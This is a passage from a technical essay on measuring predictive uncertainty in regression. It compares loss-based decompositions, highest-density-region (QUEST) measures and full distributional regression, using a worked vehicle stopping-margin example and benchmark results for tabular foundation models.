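The pairs include each network with itself. The function G(m, s) = 2sφ(m/s) + m[2Φ(m/s) − 1] is the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean m and standard deviation s, where φ is the standard normal density. The function g(m, v) is the density at m of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v.

Applied to the three two-network ensembles with a total variance of 5, the formulas give the following (each figure rounded separately):

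| Pair of networks | CRPS: aleatoric | CRPS: epistemic | CRPS: total | Quadratic: aleatoric | Quadratic: epistemic | Quadratic: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast | 1.26 | 0 | 1.26 | −0.126 | 0 | −0.126 |
| Different spreads | 1.13 | 0.07 | 1.19 | −0.188 | 0.031 | −0.157 |
| Different means | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.28 | −0.282 | 0.138 | −0.144 |

The CRPS ranks the pair with different means as the most uncertain overall, while entropy ranked it as the least. The quadratic score ranks the pair with different spreads last. The rankings differ, but each total is correct for its own loss. If the means move apart to 10 and 30 metres, the epistemic term of the CRPS rises from 0.72 to 4.72, a much larger change than in mutual information but smaller than in the variance-based term.

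Another combination takes both the forecast and the truth from the individual networks and averages the divergence over all pairs. For the CRPS, the quadratic score and squared error, whose divergences are symmetric, this average is exactly twice the excess risk. For the logarithmic score it is the average of ½[(σⱼ² + (μᵢ − μⱼ)²)/σᵢ² − 1], which is 4.0 for the pair with different means. This is a fourth candidate for the "entropy-based epistemic uncertainty" of the same two networks, in addition to the three already in use.

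Collapsing the ensemble into a single Gaussian deserves some suspicion, because the choice of loss then has no effect on how predictions are ranked by uncertainty. For one Gaussian, all four entropies rise with σ, so they put any set of predictions in the same order. Fishkov and colleagues accordingly found a perfect rank correlation between them.

### What the epistemic part is worth

Under this view, epistemic uncertainty is the expected reduction in loss from learning which network is right before acting. In the pair with different spreads, both networks have a mean of 20 metres. Someone who has to name a distance and is scored by squared error would say 20 whichever network was right. Learning which one was right would not reduce their loss, so the variance split is correct to give an epistemic term of zero. Someone who has to report a density would change the report, and would reduce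 their loss by 0.19 nats on average. A controller that brakes on the probability of a vehicle nearer than 15 metres might also act differently. The variance split fails only when it is used for one of these last two tasks.

These savings are expected values calculated from the ensemble, which supplies both the forecast and the truth. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part of uncertainty as the expected fall in h after new data arrive, which depends on the learning method and on how the data are gathered. For example, a thousand more photographs of dry roads would do little to improve predictions on snow. They also tested mutual information as an estimate of how far a model's entropy would fall with unlimited data. Even for very simple models that were certain to find the truth eventually, the estimate could be far off when data were scarce, because a model trained on little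 data simulates its future observations badly. They conclude that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable guide to whether the model can be trusted.

### Kernel scores and sensitivity to the tails

The CRPS-based uncertainty of the stopping-margin forecasts is 2.82 for A, 2.73 for B and 1.48 for C. It is half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. For A this is 5/√π. For B, the two draws come from the same peak half the time and are then 1.13 metres apart on average; otherwise they come from opposite peaks, 9.8 metres apart. For C, the draws come from different peaks only 7.7% of the time, which keeps the average low despite the 25-metre gap between the peaks.

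So C, the forecast with the highest collision probability, again looks the least uncertain. The CRPS entropy is the integral of F(t)(1 − F(t)) over all thresholds t, and most of A's and B's uncertainty is at thresholds well above zero, where there is no collision. At t = 0 alone, the integrand is 0.038 for C, 0.022 for A and less than one in ten million for B, which ranks them in order of danger. Integrating only over thresholds below zero gives 0.54 for C, 0.04 for A and almost zero for B. The restricted score is still proper, because it is a sum of Brier scores. Waghmare and Ziegel note numerous proposals for tailoring scores to a region of interest in this way. On the loss-based view, C can therefore come out as the most uncertain forecast, provided someone has specified that margins below zero are what matter.

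Kernel scores offer a more general way to adjust the measure. A kernel is a function that says how similar two outcomes are. Turning similarity into a dissimilarity ρ and putting it in place of the distance in the CRPS formula gives

S(P, y) = E[ρ(X, y)] − ½ E[ρ(X, X′)]

with entropy ½ E[ρ(X, X′)]. Plain distance gives the CRPS. Squared distance gives the variance, since half the average squared distance between two draws is σ². The divergence is the square of a quantity that statisticians know as the maximum mean discrepancy, up to a constant factor. According to *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023), kernel scores apply more widely than the discrepancy itself because a single observed outcome is enough to evaluate them.

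Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, build measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from strictly proper kernel scores. They prove how properties of the kernel correspond to the behaviour of the resulting measure, including its sensitivity to tails and its response to unfamiliar inputs. The stopping margins illustrate the sensitivity to tails, with C's rare peak moved from −14 to −140 in the last column.

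| Dissimilarity | A | B | C | C with the rare peak at −140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (variance) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 877 |
| Distance (CRPS) | 2.82 | 2.73 | 1.48 | 6.32 |
| 1 − exp(−distance²/8) | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The important property of a dissimilarity is how fast it grows for outcomes that are far apart. Squared distance lets a 4% chance of a remote outcome dominate the measure, while plain distance weights that outcome in proportion to how far away it is. The Gaussian kernel in the bottom row levels off, so outcomes more than about six metres apart all count as completely different, and the severity of the rare crash has no effect. A bounded kernel is useful when one outlying network might otherwise dominate the ensemble, but it is a poor choice when severity matters.

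The engineer also has to choose the width of the Gaussian kernel. With a very wide kernel, the measure becomes proportional to the variance, and with a very narrow one it ranks forecasts as the quadratic score does. Adjusting the width is a convenient way to move between these two standard measures, but the engineer needs to justify the chosen width.

With kernels, the framework of Bülte and colleagues also covers outcomes with many dimensions, and their experiments include spatial and functional data, such as maps and curves. The calculation needs only samples and a way to compare them. For an equally weighted ensemble, the epistemic part is half the average dissimilarity between two draws from the whole mixture, minus half the average dissimilarity between two draws from the same network.

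### Matching the loss to the task

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that no uncertainty measure is best for every task, so searching for one is a mistake. They distinguish the loss used to judge the system (the task loss) from the loss used to derive the measure (the uncertainty loss). They prove that the two should match for selective prediction, where a system acts only on its most certain predictions.

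The proof starts by putting the test cases in order of acceptance and computing the average loss over the first one, the first two, and so on up to all n. The task loss is the area under the curve of these averages. The first case enters every average and the last enters only one, so the case in place j has a total weight of 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n. With three cases the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. Since the weights fall from first to last, the area is smallest when the cases with the lowest expected loss come first. The model's estimate of that expected loss is the total uncertainty under the task's own loss.

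Ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone is therefore the wrong rule for selective prediction, although researchers often use that task to evaluate epistemic measures. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a companion task for which it is the right rule. The aim there is to minimise regret, which is the loss beyond what the best possible predictor would incur. A distance estimate in heavy fog, for example, may have a large expected error that no model could avoid. A system that minimises total loss should decline to make that estimate, whereas one that minimises regret should keep it.

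Hofman and colleagues worked only on classification and left regression to future work. The ordering argument carries over to regression because it uses only the expected loss of each case, but their experimental findings may not. In image classification, mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while a measure based on the zero-one loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one) was best at choosing which examples to label. They attribute the second result to the measure being zero whenever the plausible models agree on the top label, so it doesn't prioritize examples where the models' disagreement wouldn't change the answer. Similarly, the disagreement term in the variance split is zero when the networks predict equal means.

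The ranking is optimal only if the computed uncertainties track the true expected losses. A poor second-order distribution makes the ranking less reliable, even when the loss fits the task well.

### Several users, or a loss that nobody has stated

The argument holds for one decision with one known loss. Suppose a supplier sells the same stopping-margin model to two operators, one who cares only about collisions and one who needs six metres of clearance. They rank the danger of forecasts A, B and C in opposite orders. A single number can give only one order, so it must be wrong for at least one operator. Two numbers would work for both, and this is a good solution for a short, fixed list of operators. It stops working when a new operator has a limit nobody anticipated, because the probability of falling short of that limit does not follow from the probabilities for the other two.

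Even a single user can need more than h. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 0.1 and a missed collision has a loss of 0.9. At a collision probability of 5%, the best action is to carry on, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. At 55%, the best action is to brake, with an expected loss of 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045. The uncertainty is the same in both cases even though the best actions are opposite. A car that is certain to crash unless it brakes has no uncertainty in this sense. A system can use h to decide when to hand over to a fallback, but h must be reported with the recommended action, and displaying it as a level of danger would mislead.

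The CRPS, a general-purpose score, is the right number, up to a factor of two, for a population of users spread evenly over all possible thresholds and all possible trade-offs between false alarms and misses. Let a false alarm incur a loss of c and a miss a loss of 1 − c. For an event of probability p, the smallest expected loss is the lesser of (1 − p)c and p(1 − c), and its average over all c between 0 and 1 is p(1 − p)/2. That is half the entropy of the Brier score, and the CRPS integrates the Brier score over every threshold. The CRPS therefore seems a reasonable default for a weather service. For an aircraft or a ventilator, only a handful of thresholds matter and one kind of error is much worse than the other, so the CRPS mostly averages over irrelevant decisions.

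Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that the loss can be hard to specify, and mention treating it as random. Averaging over possible losses gives a single number again, but that number suits a decision-maker who must choose one action before finding out which loss applies, such as a designer fixing a rule in advance. It does not suit separate users who each know what they want.

The choice of score also affects how models compare. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that, even with unlimited data, different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, and only the true distribution is sure to do best under all of them. If the loss is unknown at training time, a team can still use a strictly proper rule to train a model that outputs a full distribution, then compute each user's number from that distribution once the user's loss is known.

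The framework also handles problems badly when the aim is to name the most likely value. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) describes proper scoring rules as ill-suited to such problems. The obvious loss is 0 for an exact hit and 1 for anything else. With a continuous outcome, every exact value has probability zero, so every action has an expected loss of 1 and every forecast looks equally uncertain. Counting answers within some tolerance as hits fixes this. The uncertainty is then one minus the largest probability in any window of the accepted width, so it depends on how tightly the probability clusters rather than on how far the outcomes spread.

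## The case for a single number based on where probability is concentrated

Variance measures distance from the mean, so it can mislead some users who want a model to predict the single most likely outcome. Goring, Paoletti and colleagues address this problem in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*. They propose measuring uncertainty by the size of the smallest set of outcomes that holds most of the probability, and call this family of measures QUEST.

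### When the target is the most likely value

The mean of forecast B is 10 metres, but B gives almost no probability to margins near 10, because its peaks are at 5.1 and 14.9. In a similar test problem from the QUEST work, a simulated agent passes an obstacle on the left or the right, and the average of the two routes runs into the obstacle. According to *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), a single-Gaussian network trained on such data centres its one peak in the empty region between the real peaks and inflates its variance to cover them. The mode is a more useful prediction here because it is at least an outcome that could happen.

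Variance can greatly overstate the uncertainty of the mode. Forecast C has its mode at 11 metres, and 92% of its outcomes lie within 2 metres of it, yet its standard deviation is 5 metres. Nearly all of its variance comes from the rare peak at −14. The distance to that peak is irrelevant to someone who only wants to name the most likely margin, because the answer "11" would be wrong just as often if the peak were at −140.

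### Whether any loss favours the mode

Statisticians call a property of a distribution elicitable if some loss makes that property the best single report, as squared error does for the mean. The zero-one loss elicits the mode for a class label but not for a continuous outcome. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that no other loss works if the outcome can have any density. That proof relies on tall, thin peaks that hold almost no probability, and such peaks are rare in practice. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved the same result for continuous densities with only one peak.

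A stopping margin illustrates the idea of the later proof. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15 metres, apart from a slight bump in the density at 6. The mode is 6, so a suitable loss must give a report of 6 a lower expected penalty than a report of 14. If the bump is at 14 instead, the report of 14 must have the lower expected penalty. As the bump shrinks, both densities approach the same flat density, so the two reports must have equal expected penalties under it. The same holds for every flat density whose range includes both points. Extending this equality in further steps shows that the loss cannot depend on the report at all.

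Goring and colleagues' objection to proper scoring rules is broader than the theorem supports, because the zero-one loss works for a user who accepts any answer within some tolerance. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that the loss with a tolerance elicits the most probable interval of a fixed length, and that essentially no other loss does. With a tolerance of half a metre, the expected loss of the best answer is 0.92 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.63 for C. Only a user who needs the exact mode of a continuous quantity has no suitable loss, and it is hard to think of a safety decision that needs it.

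A team can also find the mode without a loss function for it by taking the highest point of a full density, but the network must output that density. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, prove that no short list of standard, identifiable quantities is enough to calculate the mode. Like the mode, variance is not elicitable, but it can be calculated from the means of Y and Y², which are elicitable.

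QUEST also has a problem with non-elicitability. For a density with one peak, the smallest set that holds 90% of the probability is the shortest 90% interval. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that shortest intervals are not elicitable for several broad classes of distributions, but leave the case of Gaussian mixtures open. So a team that wants QUEST's regions also has to derive them from a density.

### The smallest region that holds the probability

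The highest density region of a density p at level 1 − α is

C_α = {y : p(y) ≥ t_α}

where t_α is the largest threshold for which the region holds a probability of at least 1 − α. One can picture lowering a horizontal line from the top of the density until the outcomes whose density is above the line have enough probability between them. No smaller set holds as much. The region always contains the mode and may consist of several pieces. *Highest‐density forecast regions for nonlinear and non‐normal time series models* proposed such regions for forecasts whose densities are lopsided or have several peaks, where an interval centred on the mean may be inappropriate.

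The local QUEST measure, the α-volume V_α(p), is the size of this region: a length for one output, an area for two. The global measure is the integrated volume,

IV(p) = ∫₀¹ V_α(p) dα

which averages the volume over all levels and so does not require a choice of α.

Goring and colleagues compute the region on a grid. Their algorithm evaluates the density at every grid point, then adds points to the region from highest to lowest density until the running total of density times cell size reaches 1 − α. With cells 10 centimetres wide, the 90% region contains about 165 cells for A, 66 for B and 37 for C. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of outputs, and Goring and colleagues list the computation needed for high-dimensional densities as a limitation.

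| Forecast | 90% region (metres) | Volume at 90% | Volume at 95% | Volume at 99% | Integrated volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one wide peak | 1.8 to 18.2 | 16.4 | 19.6 | 25.8 | 8.0 |
| B: two equal peaks | 3.5 to 6.7 and 13.3 to 16.5 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| C: a main peak and a rare disaster | 9.1 to 12.9 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 1.8 |

B's region leaves out the empty middle, so it is about half as long as B's central 90% interval. B has the same volumes as a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. C is the least uncertain forecast by volume, as it is by entropy.

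### Volume as the cost of a search

Volume is the natural measure when somebody has to search the region. Gravitational-wave detectors locate neutron-star collisions only roughly, so telescopes have to search for a flash that may peak within hours. *Rapid Bayesian position reconstruction for gravitational-wave transients* (Singer and Price, 2015) puts the uncertainty at roughly 10 to 500 square degrees of sky, while even a wide-field telescope may see only 10 or 50 at a time. The number of exposures depends on the area of the region, not on how far apart its pieces are. Astronomers calculate this area the same way QUEST does. *Prospects for characterizing Population III remnants with next-generation gravitational-wave observatories* (2026), for example, ranks the pixels of a sky map by probability and keeps the smallest set that contains the required share of the total probability.

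*Parameter estimation for binary neutron-star coalescences with realistic noise* (2014) also reports the searched area, which is the area of the smallest such region that includes the true position. This is how much sky a telescope would have to observe before finding the source. The integrated volume is the average of this quantity when the forecast is correct, because the truth is then equally likely to fall at any level of coverage. A search for the true stopping margin that started at the densest point and moved to progressively less dense ones would cover an average of 8.0 metres under A, 3.2 under B and 1.8 under C.

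No other search order has a lower average. The integrated volume is therefore the expected loss of the best action for a searcher whose loss is the number of metres searched. Loss-based measures have exactly this form, so the two approaches are closer than the argument about the mode suggests.

The volume of the region at a single probability level cannot be written as the expected loss of the best action. Information that arrives before a decision cannot raise that loss on average, but it can raise the average volume. Suppose a forecast gives 96% of the probability to a Gaussian centred on 11 with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and 4% to one centred on −14 with a standard deviation of 25 metres. The 90% region of the mixture is 3.7 metres long. If the user learned which Gaussian was right, the region would be either 3.3 or 82 metres long, with an average of 6.4, so by this measure the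 user would be less certain on average after learning more.

### Links to entropy and income inequality

Write p_α for the density restricted to its region and rescaled, and u_α for the flat density on the same region. Goring and colleagues prove that

ln V_α(p) = H(p_α) + KL(p_α ‖ u_α)

where H is differential entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The logarithm of the volume is thus the entropy inside the region plus a term for how far the density there is from flat. For A at 90%, the two terms are 2.73 and 0.07, which add up to 2.80, the logarithm of 16.4. Taking the volume instead of its logarithm also avoids negative values, one of the authors' complaints about entropy. Their other complaint is that two densities can look identical near the mode and still have very different entropies because of their tails.

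The Lorenz curve, a standard tool for studying income inequality, plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on of a population. Goring and colleagues treat the possible outcomes as the population and the density as their income. If the outcomes span a range of length 1, the Lorenz curve L satisfies

L(1 − V_α) = α

The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when probability is spread evenly and approaches 1 as it becomes more concentrated, equals 1 − 2·IV. For longer ranges, the volumes have to be divided by the length of the range. Over the 50 metres from −20 to 30, the 90% region of A takes up 33% of the range, so the remaining 67% has only 10% of the probability. The Gini coefficients are 0.68 for A, 0.87 for B and 0.93 for C.

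The paper's coverage curve, which plots V_α against α, contains more information than any single number derived from it. Two coverage curves can cross, as they do in an example with two densities on the range from 0 to 1. One density is U-shaped, with most of its probability near the ends (the Beta(½, ½) distribution), and the other is a smooth hump (the Beta(2, 2) distribution).

| Measure | U-shaped density | Hump |
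|---|---|---|
| Volume at 90% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Volume at 50% | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Integrated volume | 0.363 | 0.375 |
| Variance | 0.125 | 0.050 |

The U-shaped density is more uncertain than the hump-shaped one at 90% but less uncertain at 50%. The hump is slightly more uncertain by integrated volume and much less uncertain by variance. Goring and colleagues suggest that users who are unsure which α to choose should look at the curve itself, which means returning to a richer measure than a single number.

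### The epistemic and total measures

QUEST measures epistemic uncertainty as the volume of the second-order distribution q, using either V_α(q) or IV(q). If the forecasts are Gaussian, q is a density over pairs (μ, σ), and its volume is an area in the (μ, σ) plane. The measure is deliberately subjective, so a model that is certain of the wrong parameters has zero epistemic uncertainty, as does a model that is certain of the right ones. Goring and colleagues argue that a framework should be able to express what two equally confident models have in common, and they use the total measure to distinguish them.

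This definition does not suit deep ensembles. Two networks give two points in the plane, and points have no area, so the pair with means of 18 and 22 metres has an epistemic volume of zero, as would a pair with means of 10 and 30 metres. To get a nonzero value, a user would have to smooth the points into a density, and the amount of smoothing would largely determine the result. The area is also zero if σ is known exactly but μ is not, because q then lies along a line. The paper acknowledges that the measure is zero in such cases, although it proves that the measure meets a set of requirements adapted from earlier work.

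The total measure multiplies instead of adding, because a length in metres and an area in the parameter plane have no meaningful sum. In its simplest version,

total = V_α(p\*) / (1 − d)

where p\* is the true density and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The two distributions are the true density and the model's averaged forecast, each restricted to its own highest density region. If they agree, d is 0 and the total equals the aleatoric measure, V_α(p\*). If the regions do not overlap, d is 1 and the total is infinite.

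Suppose the true margins follow C and α is 10%, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 3.7 metres. A model that reports A has d = 0.68 and a total of 11.8 metres. A model that reports only C's main peak has d = 0.04 and a total of 3.9 metres, barely above the minimum, even though it assigns almost no probability to a collision. The logarithmic score reverses this ranking, with an excess risk of 1.4 nats for A and 12.3 nats for the main peak alone. The logarithmic score is clearly the better guide for a safety engineer here, because A at least assigns a 2.3% probability to a collision.

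Both the aleatoric and the total measure depend on the true density p\*, which nobody knows outside a simulation. Substituting the ensemble's averaged forecast for p\* makes d equal 0 by construction, so the total is the volume of the forecast. Substituting a single network gives a different answer. In the paper's tests, the integrated measure no longer performed best with that substitution, except on data with two peaks.

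### Hazards outside the region

QUEST disregards the tails by design. This helps when the tails are unreliable or extreme. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has tails so heavy that its variance is undefined, but its 90% region has a definite length that doubles when the scale doubles. Ignoring the tails also helps when a remote peak is a model error. If C came from an ensemble of 25 networks, one of which had failed in training, leaving out that network's peak would be sensible. But if the peak represents ice on the road, it accounts for almost all of the collision risk. Both cases have the same density and therefore the same volume.

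Goring and colleagues describe α as a robustness parameter that sets how much change in the tails the user considers irrelevant. On this view, an engineer who worries about 4% events should not choose an α of 10%. A smaller α brings the rare peak into the region, so anyone who looks at the region itself will see the danger. C's region includes a strip around −14 that is about 8 centimetres wide at 95% and 2.8 metres wide at 99%.

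A smaller α does not correct the ranking by volume. C has the smallest volume of the three forecasts at every level up to 99.999%. α controls how much of the rare peak counts, but no α makes the volume depend on where the peak is. Moving the peak from −14 to 36 metres, where it would be harmless, leaves every volume unchanged. The two skewed margins with collision risks of 5% and zero also have identical coverage curves, because they are mirror images, and their 90% regions are both 11.5 metres long.

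Banking regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small chosen probability, and it does not depend on how large the losses beyond that point are. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international banking standards, replaced it with expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond that point, to capture tail risk. Expected shortfall is not elicitable, so the regulators evidently did not consider elicitability essential. Volume leaves out more than value-at-risk does, because it also does not depend on which outcomes are losses. The braking equivalent of expected shortfall would be an average over the worst margins, and computing it requires the part of the distribution that QUEST trims.

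### Units and scales

Changing the unit from metres to centimetres multiplies every volume by 100, which doesn't affect the ranking of forecasts by uncertainty, but changing to a logarithmic scale can reverse it. Suppose one vehicle is about 10 metres away and another about 50, and the forecasts for the logarithms of their distances are Gaussian with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. On the logarithmic scale, the 90% regions have lengths of 0.66 and 0.33, so the nearer vehicle's position is more uncertain. In metres, the lengths are 6.6 and 16.4, so the farther vehicle's position is more uncertain.

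The mode also depends on the scale. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 1 and the median distance 10 metres, the most likely distance would be 3.7 metres, but the peak on the logarithmic scale would still correspond to 10 metres. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) calls such dependence very unnatural and adds that estimates based on averages share it. Variance and entropy can also reverse their rankings when the scale changes, so this is no reason to prefer them to volume. The ends of a central interval carry over from one scale to another, although its length does not. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) discusses regions that are the same on every scale. They contain the values with the lowest expected loss, under a loss that does not depend on the scale, so they require a loss function, which QUEST was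 meant to avoid.

A scale is easiest to justify when each unit takes the same effort to search, as with square degrees of sky. The epistemic measure rarely has such a scale. Suppose one model's distribution for σ is uniform between 1 and 3 metres, another's is uniform between 4 and 5.5 metres, and both have μ spread evenly over the same 4 metres. The 90% areas are 7.2 for the first model and 5.4 for the second. If the engineer expresses the same distributions in terms of σ² instead, the areas are 27 and 50, and the second model becomes the more uncertain one.

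## The case for reporting the whole predictive distribution

The variances, collision probabilities and search lengths of forecasts A, B and C all came from the density of each forecast. Distributional regression predicts the whole distribution of the outcome instead of one feature of it. Its supporters conclude that a model should report the density and let users calculate the quantities they need from it.

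### One distribution for every user

*Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) illustrates the argument with a scientist who measures the yield strength of steel. The scientist does not know what anyone will build with the steel, so cannot know which errors will be serious. If the scientist reports a distribution, any later decision-maker can combine it with their own losses to find the best action.

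The calculations are short. As before, F(t) is the predicted probability of a stopping margin of at most t metres.

| What the user wants to know | Calculation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 3 metres of clearance | F(3) | 8.1% | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| Margin that 95% of stops exceed | The t at which F(t) = 0.05 | 1.8 m | 3.8 m | 8.7 m |
| Average margin in the worst 5% of stops | Mean of Y below that t | −0.3 m | 3.3 m | −9.5 m |
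| Expected repair bill at €1,000 per metre of overrun | Average of the bill over the density | €42 | €0 | €560 |

C has the best margin in the second row and the worst in the third. Even if nobody had anticipated the 3-metre limit in the first row, a stored distribution would still give the answer.

*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, calls the predictive density an essential prerequisite for estimating expected benefits or losses. This claim is too strong for someone with squared-error loss, who needs only a mean and a variance. It is about right for a forecast supplier who has many customers or does not know them. Even then, the density is enough only if it is accurate in the region the customer uses and the customer's decision depends on this outcome alone.

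### How models learn a distribution

In parametric distributional regression, the analyst picks a family of distributions and the model predicts its parameters from the input. The network that outputs a mean and a variance is the Gaussian case. A gamma or log-normal family allows skew, and a Student's t allows heavy tails. All of these have a single peak, so none can represent B or C.

A mixture density network outputs the weights, means and variances of several Gaussians:

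p(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ²(x))

Training minimises −ln p(y | x). Two components reproduce B and C exactly. But the far tails are always Gaussian, because the widest component eventually dominates them. Training can also fail when one component shrinks onto a single example, since the density there can grow without limit.

Quantile regression estimates the outcome at a list of probability levels, and software interpolates between them. If a team trains the levels separately, the estimates can come out in the wrong order, and the method gives no information beyond the outermost levels. Yu, Sung and Ahmed (2026) state in *FIRE* that K evenly spaced quantiles determine the cumulative distribution to within 1/(K + 1), which is 10 percentage points for the nine deciles. The deciles of C all lie between 9.5 and 12.3 metres, so a user who received only those would not see the icy peak,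 though ninety-nine quantiles would reveal it.

A normalising flow passes a standard normal variable z through a learned, increasing function y = g(z), whose shape depends on the input. The density of y is the density of z divided by the slope of g. The straight line g(z) = 10 + 5z gives A. To give B, g must rise from 8 to 12 metres while z increases by less than 0.005, because B has almost no probability between those distances. A gentler slope would put too much probability there. Flows can approximate almost any smooth density, but they need data to learn the right shape for g.

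Networks can also divide the range of outcomes into bins and predict a probability for each, as a classifier does. Dividing each probability by the width of its bin gives a density that can have any number of peaks, although detail finer than a bin is lost. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, works this way. Researchers pretrain such models on millions of synthetic tables. The user supplies a table of examples and a new row, and the model returns a predictive distribution for that row without further training. Another such model, TabICL, returns quantiles instead.

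Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, compared these approaches on 39 real datasets. With 50 examples, a foundation model had the best quadratic score on 82% of the datasets, and with 1,000 examples, on 92%. Only 16 datasets had 20,000 examples, and a foundation model came first on 75% of those. In a case study on estimating the redshift of galaxies from their brightness in five colour bands, TabPFN given 50,000 galaxies outperformed every conventional method, including those trained on 500,000.

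With 50 examples of video-processing times, however, a simple log-normal model beat the foundation models because its assumed shape gave a better right tail. On a retail dataset whose outcomes cluster at certain values, an ordinary binned network stayed ahead of them even with 20,000 examples. Calibration followed a different pattern from accuracy. From 5,000 examples upwards, the TabPFN variants fell to the middle of the calibration ranking, and mixture density networks were usually best. A model can therefore have the best density score and still produce probabilities that match observed frequencies less closely than a competitor's.

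### What changes when the training score changes

Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, object that standard benchmarks evaluate these models almost entirely by the error of their predicted mean and ignore most of their output. They also ask whether the choice of training score affects the distribution a model learns. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the true distribution, any strictly proper score would lead to the same result.

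Their main tool was a family of kernel scores in which the dissimilarity is the distance raised to a power β. Setting β = 1 gives the CRPS, and at β = 2 the score reduces to the squared error of the mean. With a small β, the score penalizes rare, large errors only lightly. They compared a forecaster who is always 0.1 too high with one who is exact except for an error of 2 on one-fifteenth of the inputs. At β = 0.2 the average penalties are 0.63 and 0.08, so the forecaster with the rare large error scores much better. At β = 2 the penalties are 0.01 and 0.27, so the forecaster who is always slightly too high scores better.

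Landsgesell and colleagues started from a version of TabPFN with additional pretraining on real data. They fine-tuned separate copies with different scores, then tested each copy on many scores. The tests used a benchmark of 101 regression datasets from *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026). Each dataset went through five rounds of training and testing, with at most 2,400 training rows and 600 test rows per round.

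The copies often did not do best on the score they were trained on. The copy trained with β = 0.5 ranked among the best at every β tested, while copies trained with a larger β did not consistently lead at the β used to train them. Training on squared error reduced the root-mean-square error by about 1% on average, and brought smaller gains or losses on a family of density-based scores. Landsgesell and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and they recommend treating the training score as another setting to tune.

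The differences between good models are small. In the September 2026 results of *ScoringBench*, EXAONE Tabular and the third version of TabPFN led on the CRPS, with average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73. The best fine-tuned copy had an average rank of 11.1, against 18.2 for the same model without fine-tuning, but the effect size was negligible by the usual convention. The advantage over boosted decision trees, the previous standard for tabular data, was statistically significant. The limit of 2,400 rows probably exaggerates this advantage somewhat, since trees benefit more from large training sets.

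### Outcomes that go wrong together

A distribution for each prediction is still not enough when a decision depends on several outcomes at once. Suppose ten cars in a convoy each have a 4% chance of failing to stop and colliding. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of three or more collisions is 0.6%. If the only cause is ice that covers the whole road, either all ten cars collide or none does, so the chance is 4%. The ten separate forecasts are identical in the two cases. An ambulance service that can handle only two collisions therefore needs the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of outcomes.

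*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a coin. One forecaster believes that each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. Another believes there is a 2/3 probability that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 probability that it always lands tails. Both give a 2/3 probability of heads on any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of one in 59,049, while the second gives it one in three.

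In another example, a service recommends two films and succeeds if the customer likes at least one. Customers come in two equally common types. One type almost certainly likes film 1 and is very unlikely to like film 2, and the other type has the opposite tastes, so each film has a 50% chance with an unknown customer. Films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance. If the service picks the two films with the highest individual chances, it recommends films 3 and 4, with a 13% risk that the customer likes neither. Recommending films 1 and 2 would almost always succeed.

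Wen and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected reward lost by acting on a model's prediction. Let d be the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal joint prediction and the model's, for the outcomes that affect the decision. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most √(2d). A divergence of 0.005 therefore limits the loss to 0.1. The bound is weak for rare disasters, since limiting the loss to 0.001 requires a divergence of 0.0000005.

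An ensemble can make joint predictions without extra components. For each network, one multiplies its probabilities for the separate outcomes, then averages the products over the networks. If the networks disagree about the road surface, the outcomes are correlated in the averaged prediction. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested this method on synthetic yes-or-no problems with two inputs. A deep ensemble and a single ordinary network had almost the same error, both on single predictions (0.128 and 0.129) and on ten predictions at once (1.356 and 1.367). Adding a fixed random function to each network, which keeps the networks' predictions different where data are scarce, reduced the joint error to 1.015. In a task where the system had to choose repeatedly and learn from the rewards, success correlated strongly with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly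 with that of single ones. These results come from small classification problems and may not carry over to regression, but they are a reason to test an ensemble's joint predictions before relying on them.

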